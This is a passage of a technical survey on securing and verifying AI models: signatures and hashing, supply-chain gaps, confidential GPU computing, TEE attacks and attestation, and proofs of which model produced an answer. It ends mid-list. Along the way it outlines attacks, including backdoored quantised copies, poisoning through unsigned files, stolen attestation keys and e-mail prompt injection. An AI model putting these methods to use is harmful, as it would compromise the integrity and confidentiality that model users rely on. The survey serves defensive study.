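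Signature checking has lagged behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the user. A checksum detects a corrupted download but doesn't by itself show who published the file. Kliukovkin (2026) similarly reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that producers have begun signing, but checks are still manual when a model goes into service.

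Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. KServe would refuse to start a model if the check failed for any reason, including a missing signature. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. This means such an attacker could keep the model from starting, but Kliukovkin considers that the right trade-off. His design also has a mode that starts the model anyway and reports the problem, but he intends it only for a limited transition period and says it gives no guarantee of integrity.

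### Why size matters

Large models are slow to check because an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 processes a file block by block. Each step needs the previous result, so a computer can't easily split the work. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that a 100 GB model can take several minutes.

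Sentry hashes the model on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs models. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many of them at once, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Gan and Ghodsi measured a speedup of up to 269 times over a CPU with the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, the same GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times faster, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a GPU made for data centres, reached a speedup of 52 times on GPT2-XL.

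The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to models that need several GPUs. The root of a Merkle tree also differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the signer and the verifier have to agree on a hashing method.

Kliukovkin measured a simpler remedy, hashing the model while it downloads. He used 140 GB of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters.

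| Method | Time | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 37 minutes | – |
| Hash during the download | 37 minutes | Less than 0.1% |
| Hash after the download | 57 minutes | 53% |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing afterwards means reading the whole file from disk again. Kliukovkin ran these tests on one machine with a modest disk, so the times would differ on other machines. A faster hash would help more when the model is already on fast local storage and the operator wants to check it before every use.

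Someone could change a model after it has been checked. In KServe, for example, the download step doesn't run again if only the main program restarts, so the program would reuse the stored files without a new check. Spoczynski and Melara describe a narrower gap between check and use, in which an attacker with access to the GPU's memory changes the weights after the CPU has verified them. Sentry narrows this gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU.

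### Checking one record in a million

Datasets need signatures too. Gan and Ghodsi cite research on datasets that consist of links to files on other people's websites. When the domain name of one of those websites expires, an attacker can register it and replace the files. A signed list of hashes would expose the replacement.

To let an auditor check one record without the rest of the dataset, the signer can use a Merkle tree. Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its model on eight letters, A to H, and signs the root of their tree. To prove that letter C is in the set, it gives an auditor the letter and three hashes: one for D, one for the pair AB, and one for the group EFGH. The auditor then does the following:

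1. Hash C, and combine the result with the hash of D to get the hash of CD.
2. Combine this with the hash of AB to get the hash of ABCD.
3. Combine this with the hash of EFGH to get the root, and compare it with the signed one.

Each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of letters the tree can hold, so a proof in a tree of *n* letters needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For 1,000,000 letters, this is about 19.9, which rounds up to the 20 hashes mentioned earlier. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, whereas the hashes of all the letters would take 32 MB. For a billion letters, the proof would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

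Building the tree can also be fast. NVIDIA reports that a GPU can build one with about four million entries in 11.5 milliseconds, though that figure is for a hash function suited to zero-knowledge proofs, not for SHA-256.

Like any commitment to a dataset, the root doesn't prove that the hospital trained its model on these letters. The hospital also can't use a simple tree like this to prove that a letter is absent. Because the proof for C includes the hash of letter D, the hospital needs to mix a random value into each hash to keep D secret.

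Training software usually shuffles its data and often mixes records from several providers, which makes a tree with a fixed order awkward to use. In this case, Sentry hashes each record and keeps a running sum of the hashes for each provider. Shuffling doesn't change the sums because the order of addition doesn't matter. In tests with small batches, these checks took 13% of the data-processing time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on a CPU.

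### Bills of materials and content credentials

A manifest lists a model's files, but not necessarily what went into making them. A bill of materials can list these inputs, such as the base model, the training datasets and the software. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, has a version for machine learning. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, an organisation can search its bills of materials for every model that used it. OpenSSF plans to generate bills of materials for models on public hubs, partly for this purpose. The search will miss any model whose bill omits the dataset, even if the model's author signed the bill.

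Content credentials record the origin of outputs such as images. Under the C2PA standard, the program that creates an image can attach a signed manifest stating who made it, how, and from which other images. Balan and colleagues describe two ways to bind the manifest to the image. A hard binding is a hash. A soft binding is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content. Unlike a hash, a soft binding can still identify the image after its size or format changes. Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E, for example, attach manifests that mark their images as synthetic. But people can strip the manifest from a file, so an image without one may still be synthetic.

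### Stolen keys and late revocation

All of these signatures depend on the signer's key. Gan and Ghodsi assume that signers are secure and that the certificate system works. Spoczynski and Melara list ways these assumptions could fail, including stolen keys, attacks on the authorities that issue certificates, and false timestamps. Someone who steals a company's private key can sign a malicious model that passes every signature check.

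The company can revoke the key by announcing that nobody should trust it any more, but this doesn't protect users until they learn of it. If a thief steals the key on Monday, the company notices on Friday, and the hospital updates its list of revoked keys on Sunday, the hospital could load a malicious model at any point before that update. Some users may never check such a list. NVIDIA's published instructions cover installing a tool, downloading the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and running the check, but they don't include a separate step for revocation.

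Revoking the stolen key can also invalidate good models, because users who reject everything signed with it will reject the models that the company signed before Monday. They can keep those models only if they have a reliable record of when each signature was made, which is one reason an attacker might want to falsify timestamps.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce this problem, because a key stolen after its certificate expires is of little use. But an attacker who takes over the developer's account could request new certificates. The log would record them, but people might load a model signed under one before anyone noticed the entries.

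An attacker may not need a signing key. Kliukovkin points out that someone who controls the storage could replace the current model with an older version that has a known flaw, and the signature would still be valid because the developer signed that version too. His design therefore checks the model's name and, where possible, its version, but he leaves open how to ensure that a version is recent.

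Signing can fail without any theft, as it did at Hugging Face. The site let authors sign changes to their models and showed whether each signature was valid. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish the authors' public keys, and that the researchers found few of them on public key servers. Outsiders therefore generally had to trust the site's own validity checks, which would have been worthless if an attacker had taken over the site. Josefsson thinks newer signing tools are even worse at distributing public keys than PGP, the older system Hugging Face used, because their developers have given up on solving the problem.

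### Files that no signature covers

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Developers often sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings that control how a program uses the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes these unsigned files without invalidating the signature. Signing all of the files and checking them when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the study, this is rare on open model hubs.

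Adapters create a similar gap. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without changing the original file. If the hospital downloads a signed model from one company and an adapter from a stranger, the model's signature stays valid whatever the adapter does. Even if the stranger signs the adapter, neither signature covers the combination. Merging combines the weights of several models into a new file, which doesn't match any of the original signatures. Whoever merged the models can sign the result, but that signature doesn't prove which models went into it. Spoczynski and Melara say that current signing systems can't efficiently verify this kind of ancestry.

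The same problem affects quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that they can run on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the developer often makes the quantised copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that this person can sign a backdoored copy as easily as a clean one. To verify that the copy came from the original, a checker has to repeat the quantisation and compare the hashes.

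Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough information for this. All of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which can cause small differences in rounding that change the resulting file.

They then tried to reproduce files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed more than most. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. But once they had worked out a compiler setting and, for some models, how the publisher had quantised each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. This suggests better records would solve much of the problem, at least for recent models. The researchers also found a compiler setting that gave identical results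 on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

A checker could instead accept small differences between the two files. Liu and Tsai found that statistical tests could catch random tampering above a certain amount but missed a targeted change to part of the model, so they recommend requiring an exact match.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

A model may be harmful even when its signature covers every file and the signing key is safe. If an attacker has poisoned the training data and the developer signs the model without noticing, the signature stays valid even after someone discovers the problem. Finding a backdoor requires other methods.

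Defenders of signing reply that it makes the source accountable. In OpenSSF's case study, Mihai Maruseac of Google argues that if claims about models were tamper-proof and tied to identities, people could inspect the supply chain immediately after an incident. The hospital could see who had signed the model, warn other users, and reject that signer's other models. Sigstore's developers hope to automate much of this work.

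This is a good reason to sign, but accountability begins only after someone notices the harm. Accountability also deters a well-known company more than an attacker with a throwaway account, who can open another. Insiders may be easier to trace, but only if they have to sign their work. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. Signatures could have helped identify the intern if the company had required one for every change.

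It is also harder to hold anyone accountable when several organisations have worked on a model. One may supply the data, another train the model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth compress it. If only the last one signs, its signature doesn't show whether one of the others introduced the poison. Spoczynski and Melara would like each contributor to sign separately, but their own system doesn't yet implement this.

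## Running models in hardware that proves its state

A signature can show that the hospital has the right model file, but the hospital runs that file on a rented server. The cloud company controls the server's operating system, so its staff could read patients' letters from memory or swap the program that loads the model. Confidential computing addresses this by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hospital can check what the TEE contains, through attestation, before any secret enters it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud both rent out machines that support confidential computing on GPUs.

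### One request, from the chip to the answer

Suppose the hospital wants to draft a letter on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a complete computer in software, and encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the cloud company never holds. NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with this kind of virtual machine.

NVIDIA has published few details about how confidential computing works on its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) therefore reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. The H100 belongs to the first generation of NVIDIA GPUs that support confidential computing.

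The process starts at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Neither the server's software nor the GPU's own firmware can read the private key.

When the GPU starts, its security processors load their firmware one after another, and each piece runs only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature. The GPU also hashes the firmware it loads and combines these hashes with the secret from the factory to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports about itself.

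Next, both chips report their state. The GPU's report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The Intel processor's report contains a hash of the virtual machine at launch, plus 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how these bytes are commonly used to tie the report to the certificate of the virtual machine's encrypted connection. The hospital can then tell that its connection ends inside the machine it has just checked.

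A verification program now examines the reports. For the GPU, it follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false one. It also asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Finally, it compares the hashes in the report with a signed list of reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and rejects the GPU if any hash doesn't match.

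The hospital has encrypted its model file and releases the decryption key to the virtual machine only after both chips pass. According to NVIDIA, this exchange typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. By releasing the key, the hospital also gives up custody of its weights, so mistakes in the release rules are serious. The Weight Custody Manifest, published in September 2026, has a public test suite that runs on synthetic evidence. Passing it can show that software handles those examples correctly, but not that it would handle reports from real chips.

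The hospital can now send its letter over the encrypted connection, and the virtual machine decrypts it in protected memory. To reach the GPU, the letter has to cross PCIe, a link inside the server that the cloud company could tap. The virtual machine and the GPU already share a secret, from which an H100 setup derives 44 keys for different directions and purposes. The virtual machine encrypts the letter with one of these keys and puts it in memory that both can access. The GPU then copies the letter and decrypts it. Each channel also keeps a counter, so the check fails if someone records a message and sends it again. The answer returns to the hospital by the same route.

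### What the cloud company can still see

When confidential mode is on, a firewall blocks most of the cloud company's access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested it by trying to read every address in the H100's control area. The share of reads that returned data fell from 7.94% without confidential mode to 0.02% with it, which left 1,042 addresses readable. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these addresses do, and the researchers want the company to explain why they need to stay readable.

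Gu and colleagues also examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the commands are encrypted but the markers that show which command comes next are not, so someone who controls the server could change the markers to repeat, reorder or skip commands. On another route, the time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The signal that the GPU has finished erasing old data is also unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

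None of these leaks exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But the researchers couldn't properly inspect the route that carries prompts and weights, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They saw CUDA fetch the right kinds of keys and had to infer from this how it probably uses them. They reported all of their findings to NVIDIA.

### From the H100 to Blackwell

The H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the processor, but not in the GPU's own memory. That memory sits inside the chip's package, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it.

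The links between GPUs are a bigger problem. A large model has to be split across several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one H100. NVIDIA later added a mode that allows several, but that mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for performance reasons. Someone who could tap those links might read or alter the data.

Blackwell, NVIDIA's successor to the H100 generation, closes this gap. The company says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

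It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory. Chrapek and colleagues say it does, but they had no Blackwell machine to test. In its description, NVIDIA mentions NVLink encryption but not memory encryption. Asad and Grunseid write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what Blackwell encrypts includes only copies to and from the processor, commands, and NVLink traffic. A customer who needs encrypted GPU memory should ask NVIDIA to confirm it.

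### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. The table compares its measurements with those of other researchers. Lengths are in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and the loss is the drop in tokens produced per second.

| Hardware | Model | Conditions | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
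| HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and out | 2.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once, 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% | NVIDIA |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | The same | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, 1,024 in, 256 out | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
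| One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once, patched software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |

NVIDIA's headline figure is close to its best case. Only two of its 14 settings kept at least 98% of normal throughput, and the average was about 96%. This average loss of about 4% is still small, and independent figures for well-configured systems are similar.

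The large losses come mainly from communication, because the GPU still calculates about as fast in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that this mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. Common serving software does this about 185 times per step of text generation, which adds more than 2 milliseconds. For a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, this cut throughput by a third. Bundling the pieces of work removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the pieces separately, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them in one bundle.

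The 34–39% loss has another cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, standard software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Patched software moves the copying to a separate worker, so copying and computation overlap again.

Encrypting NVLink reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10–18%, and software can't remove this loss. Customers can avoid some of it by not splitting a model across more GPUs than it needs. With four B200s instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much to encryption and still produced 94% as many tokens. The loss is largest for short answers, because traffic between GPUs is heaviest while the model reads the prompt. A hospital that wants one-line summaries of long letters would therefore lose more than one that wants full drafts.

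Training also involves heavy traffic between GPUs. On eight B200s, each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters, and 24% longer when the same model used 8-bit numbers.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures. But they compared the same machine with confidential mode on and off, and published the unflattering results too. They didn't test whether the protection works or measure how long start-up and attestation take.

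A user with a small workload may not need a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B in a TEE on Intel processors alone and generally lost less than 10% of throughput on a single processor. For small batches, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the processors. This cost advantage disappeared with large batches or longer inputs, so using processors alone would suit a hospital that drafts a few short letters at a time. The processors also encrypt their main memory, which the H100 doesn't.

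### Attacks by someone who can reach the machine

In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks on trusted execution environments, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require physical access to the server and exploit the way processors encrypt main memory.

Sakurai explains that this encryption is deterministic, so while the key stays the same, the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats and learn from the pattern. A bare hash of "yes" or "no" has a similar weakness.

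According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), recent physical attacks, including TEE.fail, extracted the keys that sign attestation reports for SGX, an older Intel trusted execution environment (TEE) that should have protected them. The attacks also affect TDX, the newer Intel technology behind confidential virtual machines, which relies on SGX to sign its reports.

Stealing an attestation key is worse than stealing one letter, because the thief can use it to sign false reports. The thief could then pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine TEE, and the hospital would send its model's decryption key to that machine. The GPU's own key wouldn't prevent this, since the virtual machine handles the letters before the GPU does and fully controls the GPU's settings.

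Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000, which is within the budget of the lowest tier on RAND's scale of attackers. For most attackers, the harder part is getting physical access to the machine.

Intel and AMD responded that this kind of tampering falls outside their threat models. A full fix would require new hardware. An earlier version of SGX for consumer machines varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. In 2026, Intel proposed a partial remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsements, which lets a machine's owner sign a certificate of ownership.

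Researchers have since published other kinds of attack. Gu and colleagues cite TELESCOPE (2026), which leaks data from TDX through the processor's performance counters. Sakurai describes a 2026 attack on the connection between a user and a TEE, in which an attacker in the middle reuses the details from a genuine report in their own connection to the user. This attack works if the report is tied only to a nonce, but if the report is tied to the connection's certificate, as in the hospital's case, the attacker also needs a stolen private key.

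### Tying a machine to a guarded place

Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. An attacker could buy a server, keep it at home, and pass it off as one in a cloud company's data centre. Two proposals are meant to prevent this.

Proof of Cloud adds a report from a second source, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip, or a software version of one, that also records hashes of what a machine loads as it starts. The cloud company issues a certificate for each TPM in its data centres. The hospital requests reports from the TPM and the processor, then checks that they match on the parts of start-up that both cover. If an attacker ran the virtual machine at home and borrowed a TPM report from a real data centre, the two reports would normally differ.

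A customer who rents a whole server and installs its software might mix reports in subtler ways, so the design also links the processor's report to the TPM. The report includes the TPM's public signing key, and the TPM signs with the matching private key only if the approved software has started. This link is weaker when the cloud company runs the virtual machines itself, and it then depends on the company operating its TPMs honestly. Rezabek and colleagues built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's equivalent, which can't record software loaded after launch in the same way.

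TEE Anchor does not use a TPM. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation collects the identifiers of its own machines and signs a certificate for each. The hospital first performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier matches one of the organisation's certificates. In Sakurai's tests, this added about 5 milliseconds, whereas a TPM report takes roughly 300 to 550.

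This check can also stop reports forged with a stolen attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, so a forged report still carries that processor's identifier. If the organisation has never certified that processor, the hospital will reject the report. But the forgery would succeed if the key came from one of the organisation's own machines, for example because someone attacked the machine before delivery. Once the organisation knows about the problem, it can revoke the machine's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

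Both proposals bring back some of the trust that confidential computing was meant to remove. With Proof of Cloud, the hospital must trust the cloud company to guard its buildings and certify only the TPMs inside them. With TEE Anchor, it must trust whichever organisation signed the certificate to do much the same. The hospital would still be protected from a dishonest cloud administrator who logs in remotely, but not from a dishonest technician who can open the server.

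Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is reasonable because a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack. This is a good argument about what the company would choose to do, but it is weaker when applied to a single technician who takes a bribe or a government that can order the company to cooperate.

The hospital could instead spread its trust across several organisations. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which takes a different approach from the paper of the same name, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members must approve each addition by majority vote, and their checks may include visiting the machine. Sakurai objects that this is slow and expensive compared with letting each organisation sign for its own machines. But in TEE Anchor, a single careless or dishonest organisation can certify a bad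 machine.

### After start-up

Even a genuine report from a well-guarded machine tells the hospital only part of what it wants to know, because the processor measures the virtual machine when it launches. If an attacker later takes over the program that serves the model, for instance by exploiting a bug in how it reads e-mails, the launch measurement stays the same. A fresh report would contain that same measurement with a new nonce. Sakurai considers bugs in the customer's own software outside the scope of a TEE.

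Intel TDX has additional registers that can record software loaded after launch, and nobody can erase an entry. The hospital's program could use them to record each adapter it loads. But the program itself has to make the entry, so an attacker who controls the program could load an adapter without recording it.

Attestation also identifies software without checking it for flaws, so a flawed version passes if it is on the reference list. NVIDIA supplies reference values for its own firmware and drivers, but the hospital has to decide which virtual machine and which model to approve. The TEE protects the hospital's agent from the cloud company, but it won't stop the agent from following an instruction hidden in a stranger's e-mail and sending out the letters.

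Software is harder to judge when its source code is secret. Rezabek and colleagues point out that some cloud companies place their own software layer between the customer's operating system and the hardware. If that layer's code is public, outsiders can build it and check that they get the same hash. Microsoft's version on Azure used to be closed-source, so customers could identify it but could not inspect what it did.

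### Attesting to a model's properties

An attestation report can also cover what a program did with a model. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove properties of large language models, such as a test score or the data used for fine-tuning.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how the hospital's model scores on a medical test, but the hospital won't hand over the weights. In PAL\*M, a known program inside a confidential virtual machine does the following:

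1. It loads the model, its tokenizer and the test questions, and hashes each of them.
2. It runs the test on the GPU and hashes the resulting score.
3. It places these hashes in the space that the processor's report leaves free, together with the GPU's own attestation.
4. The processor's attestation system signs the report, and the hospital passes it to the regulator along with the score.

The regulator checks the signature, confirms that the program is the approved one, and compares the hash of the test with a value from an authority it trusts. It then knows, without seeing the weights, that this model received this score on this test. It has to trust the hardware and the measuring program, but it doesn't have to rely on a signer's honesty, as it would with an ordinary signed test score.

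The same method could help with quantised models, since a signature alone doesn't link a copy to its original. With PAL\*M, whoever makes the copy can quantise the model inside the TEE and get a report linking the original's hash to the copy's. Several reports can form a chain. For example, one might show that the hospital fine-tuned a model on an approved set of letters, and another that the resulting model wrote a particular answer.

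Large datasets complicate the hashing. They may not fit into protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and someone could change the disk in the meantime. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when it reads it and, like Sentry, combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order. It multiplies them instead of adding them:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^M_b

Here M is the collection of records, h(b) turns a record b into a large number, and M_b is how many times b occurs. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, a number system in which results stay below a fixed size. The order of the records doesn't affect the result, so an attacker might try to swap records on the disk. To detect this, the program attaches each record's position to it before hashing. If the program requests record 7 and receives record 12, the final value will be wrong.

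Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M with an H100 and an Intel processor. They report overheads below 11% for common operations, compared with doing the same work in the TEE without PAL\*M. The overhead was much larger when the program read data from disk. Computing statistics on a collection of books took 332 minutes without PAL\*M and 577 with it, an increase of 74%. (The researchers report 43% because they divide the extra time by the longer total.) When the data fitted into protected memory, the program could hash it once at the start, and the increase was 0.02%.

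The researchers also checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and confirmed that its guarantees hold under their threat model. They assume the processor and GPU can be trusted, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing). Someone who had stolen an attestation key from an Intel processor could therefore invent a test score and sign a report that looked genuine.

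## Checking which model produced an answer

Suppose the hospital stops running its own model and sends its prompts to a provider over the internet. It pays for a particular model and gets text back, but the text doesn't show which model wrote it. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller model. It could also change the model for ordinary reasons, such as fixing a bug, without telling anyone. An auditor who tested the model in March couldn't tell whether the hospital was still using it in May.

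Attestation could show which model produced an answer if the provider ran the model in a TEE and gave its customers the hardware's reports. Otherwise, the hospital can ask for a mathematical proof or have someone check a sample of the answers.

### What a model's name refers to

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a safety claim is useful to others only if they can tell which system it concerns. In ordinary software, a hash or version number usually identifies the system. A hosted model's name refers to a configuration that includes weights, system prompt, safety filters, hardware and serving software, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable over a period, or for a group of users, if it refers to the same configuration every time.

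In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model's name didn't change, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied. If someone repeated one of their tests and got a different result, the original finding might be wrong, the method might differ, or OpenAI might have changed the model.

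OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a short code that identifies the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names from one account with fixed settings, so any variation should have come from OpenAI's side.

Each model name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. This was true even of dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which are supposed to refer to fixed versions. Names without a date are aliases, which OpenAI can point to a newer version. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed at the time. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 fingerprints with the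 dated version of GPT-4.1.

These results don't show that OpenAI changed any model's weights, since a different server or a software update might be enough to change the fingerprint. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained exactly what the fingerprint covers, so customers can't use it to tell a harmless change from an important one. The company has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

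An outsider could instead try to identify the model by its behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis cite LLMmap, a method that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. Small changes within one model are harder to detect, however. A provider that recognises the test questions can also tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did, so the tester has to disguise the questions as normal traffic.

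### Proving an answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital wouldn't have to infer anything from behaviour. The process has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. An auditor who has tested those weights can confirm that the commitment matches them.
2. The provider rewrites the model's calculations as equations that use only addition and multiplication of whole numbers.
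3. The provider answers the hospital's prompt, keeps the intermediate values, and computes a proof that they satisfy all the equations.
4. The hospital's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

Most of a language model's work already consists of additions and multiplications, which makes the second step easier. A typical calculation has the form a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are values from the previous layer, the w's are weights, and φ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The weights are usually fractions, so the provider scales and rounds them to whole numbers. Functions like φ are awkward to write as additions and multiplications, so many systems list the permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and prove that every pair the model used appears there.

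Checking a proof can take much less computation than repeating the original work. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, gives C. If each has 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the calculation in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The hospital could instead choose a random list of numbers, r, and check whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use related methods to check very large sets of equations without revealing the weights. The random numbers must be chosen after the provider has committed to its claim, because otherwise it could prepare a false claim that passes.

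A valid proof doesn't cover a filter that the provider applies to the answer afterwards, unless the equations include the filter too.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proving takes about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems with a reported baseline, proving takes roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model. The table also includes *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which measures proofs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and *Sable* (2026), which describes a faster system for large models.

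| Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (0.1 billion parameters) | 32 CPU threads | 6.5 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion) | 32 CPU threads | 33 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 (13 billion), with the zkLLM system | One A100 GPU | 0.4 s | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | One GPU with 3.5 times as many cores as an A100 | 0.015–0.024 s | *Sable* |

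The test conditions differ too much to rank the systems. The GPT-2 tests used only 16 tokens, while zkLLM's 803 seconds covered 2,048, and a longer text spreads any fixed overhead over more tokens. Results also vary widely between systems. *Toward Web 4.0* (May 2026) gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model with the zkPyTorch system.

At *Sable*'s rate, a proof for 1,000 tokens of prompt and answer would take 15 to 24 seconds. That is much faster than zkLLM, but *Sable*'s proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they may reveal something about the weights. An auditor who already has the weights could still use them, but they wouldn't suit a provider that wants to keep its weights secret from customers. *Sable*'s comparison also includes FlashProve, which does hide secret inputs and takes about as long as *Sable* per parameter used. FlashProve has also produced proofs for a much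 larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

Compressing a model's weights reduces the resources needed to run it, but may not reduce those needed to prove that it produced an answer. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, cutting GPT-2's weights from 16 bits to 8 changed the proving time by less than 2%.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each half of a layer separately, and each proof is smaller than 4 KB regardless of the layer's width. An older system, EZKL, needed more than 14 MB for half a layer. *NanoZK*'s largest test used layers 768 values wide, the width of GPT-2 Small, and part of the work became slower as the layers grew.

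The newer results weaken Bicakci's judgment that proofs take too much computing power to be practical, at least for occasional audits. Proving every answer is still impractical, because generating the proof would take far more computing power than producing the answer.

### Opening a few random parts

A provider can save most of this work by proving only a small, random part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) proposed such a method. The method uses the execution trace, the list of all the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer.

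The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then does the following for each answer:

1. It runs the model, puts the trace in a Merkle tree, and sends the hospital the answer and the root.
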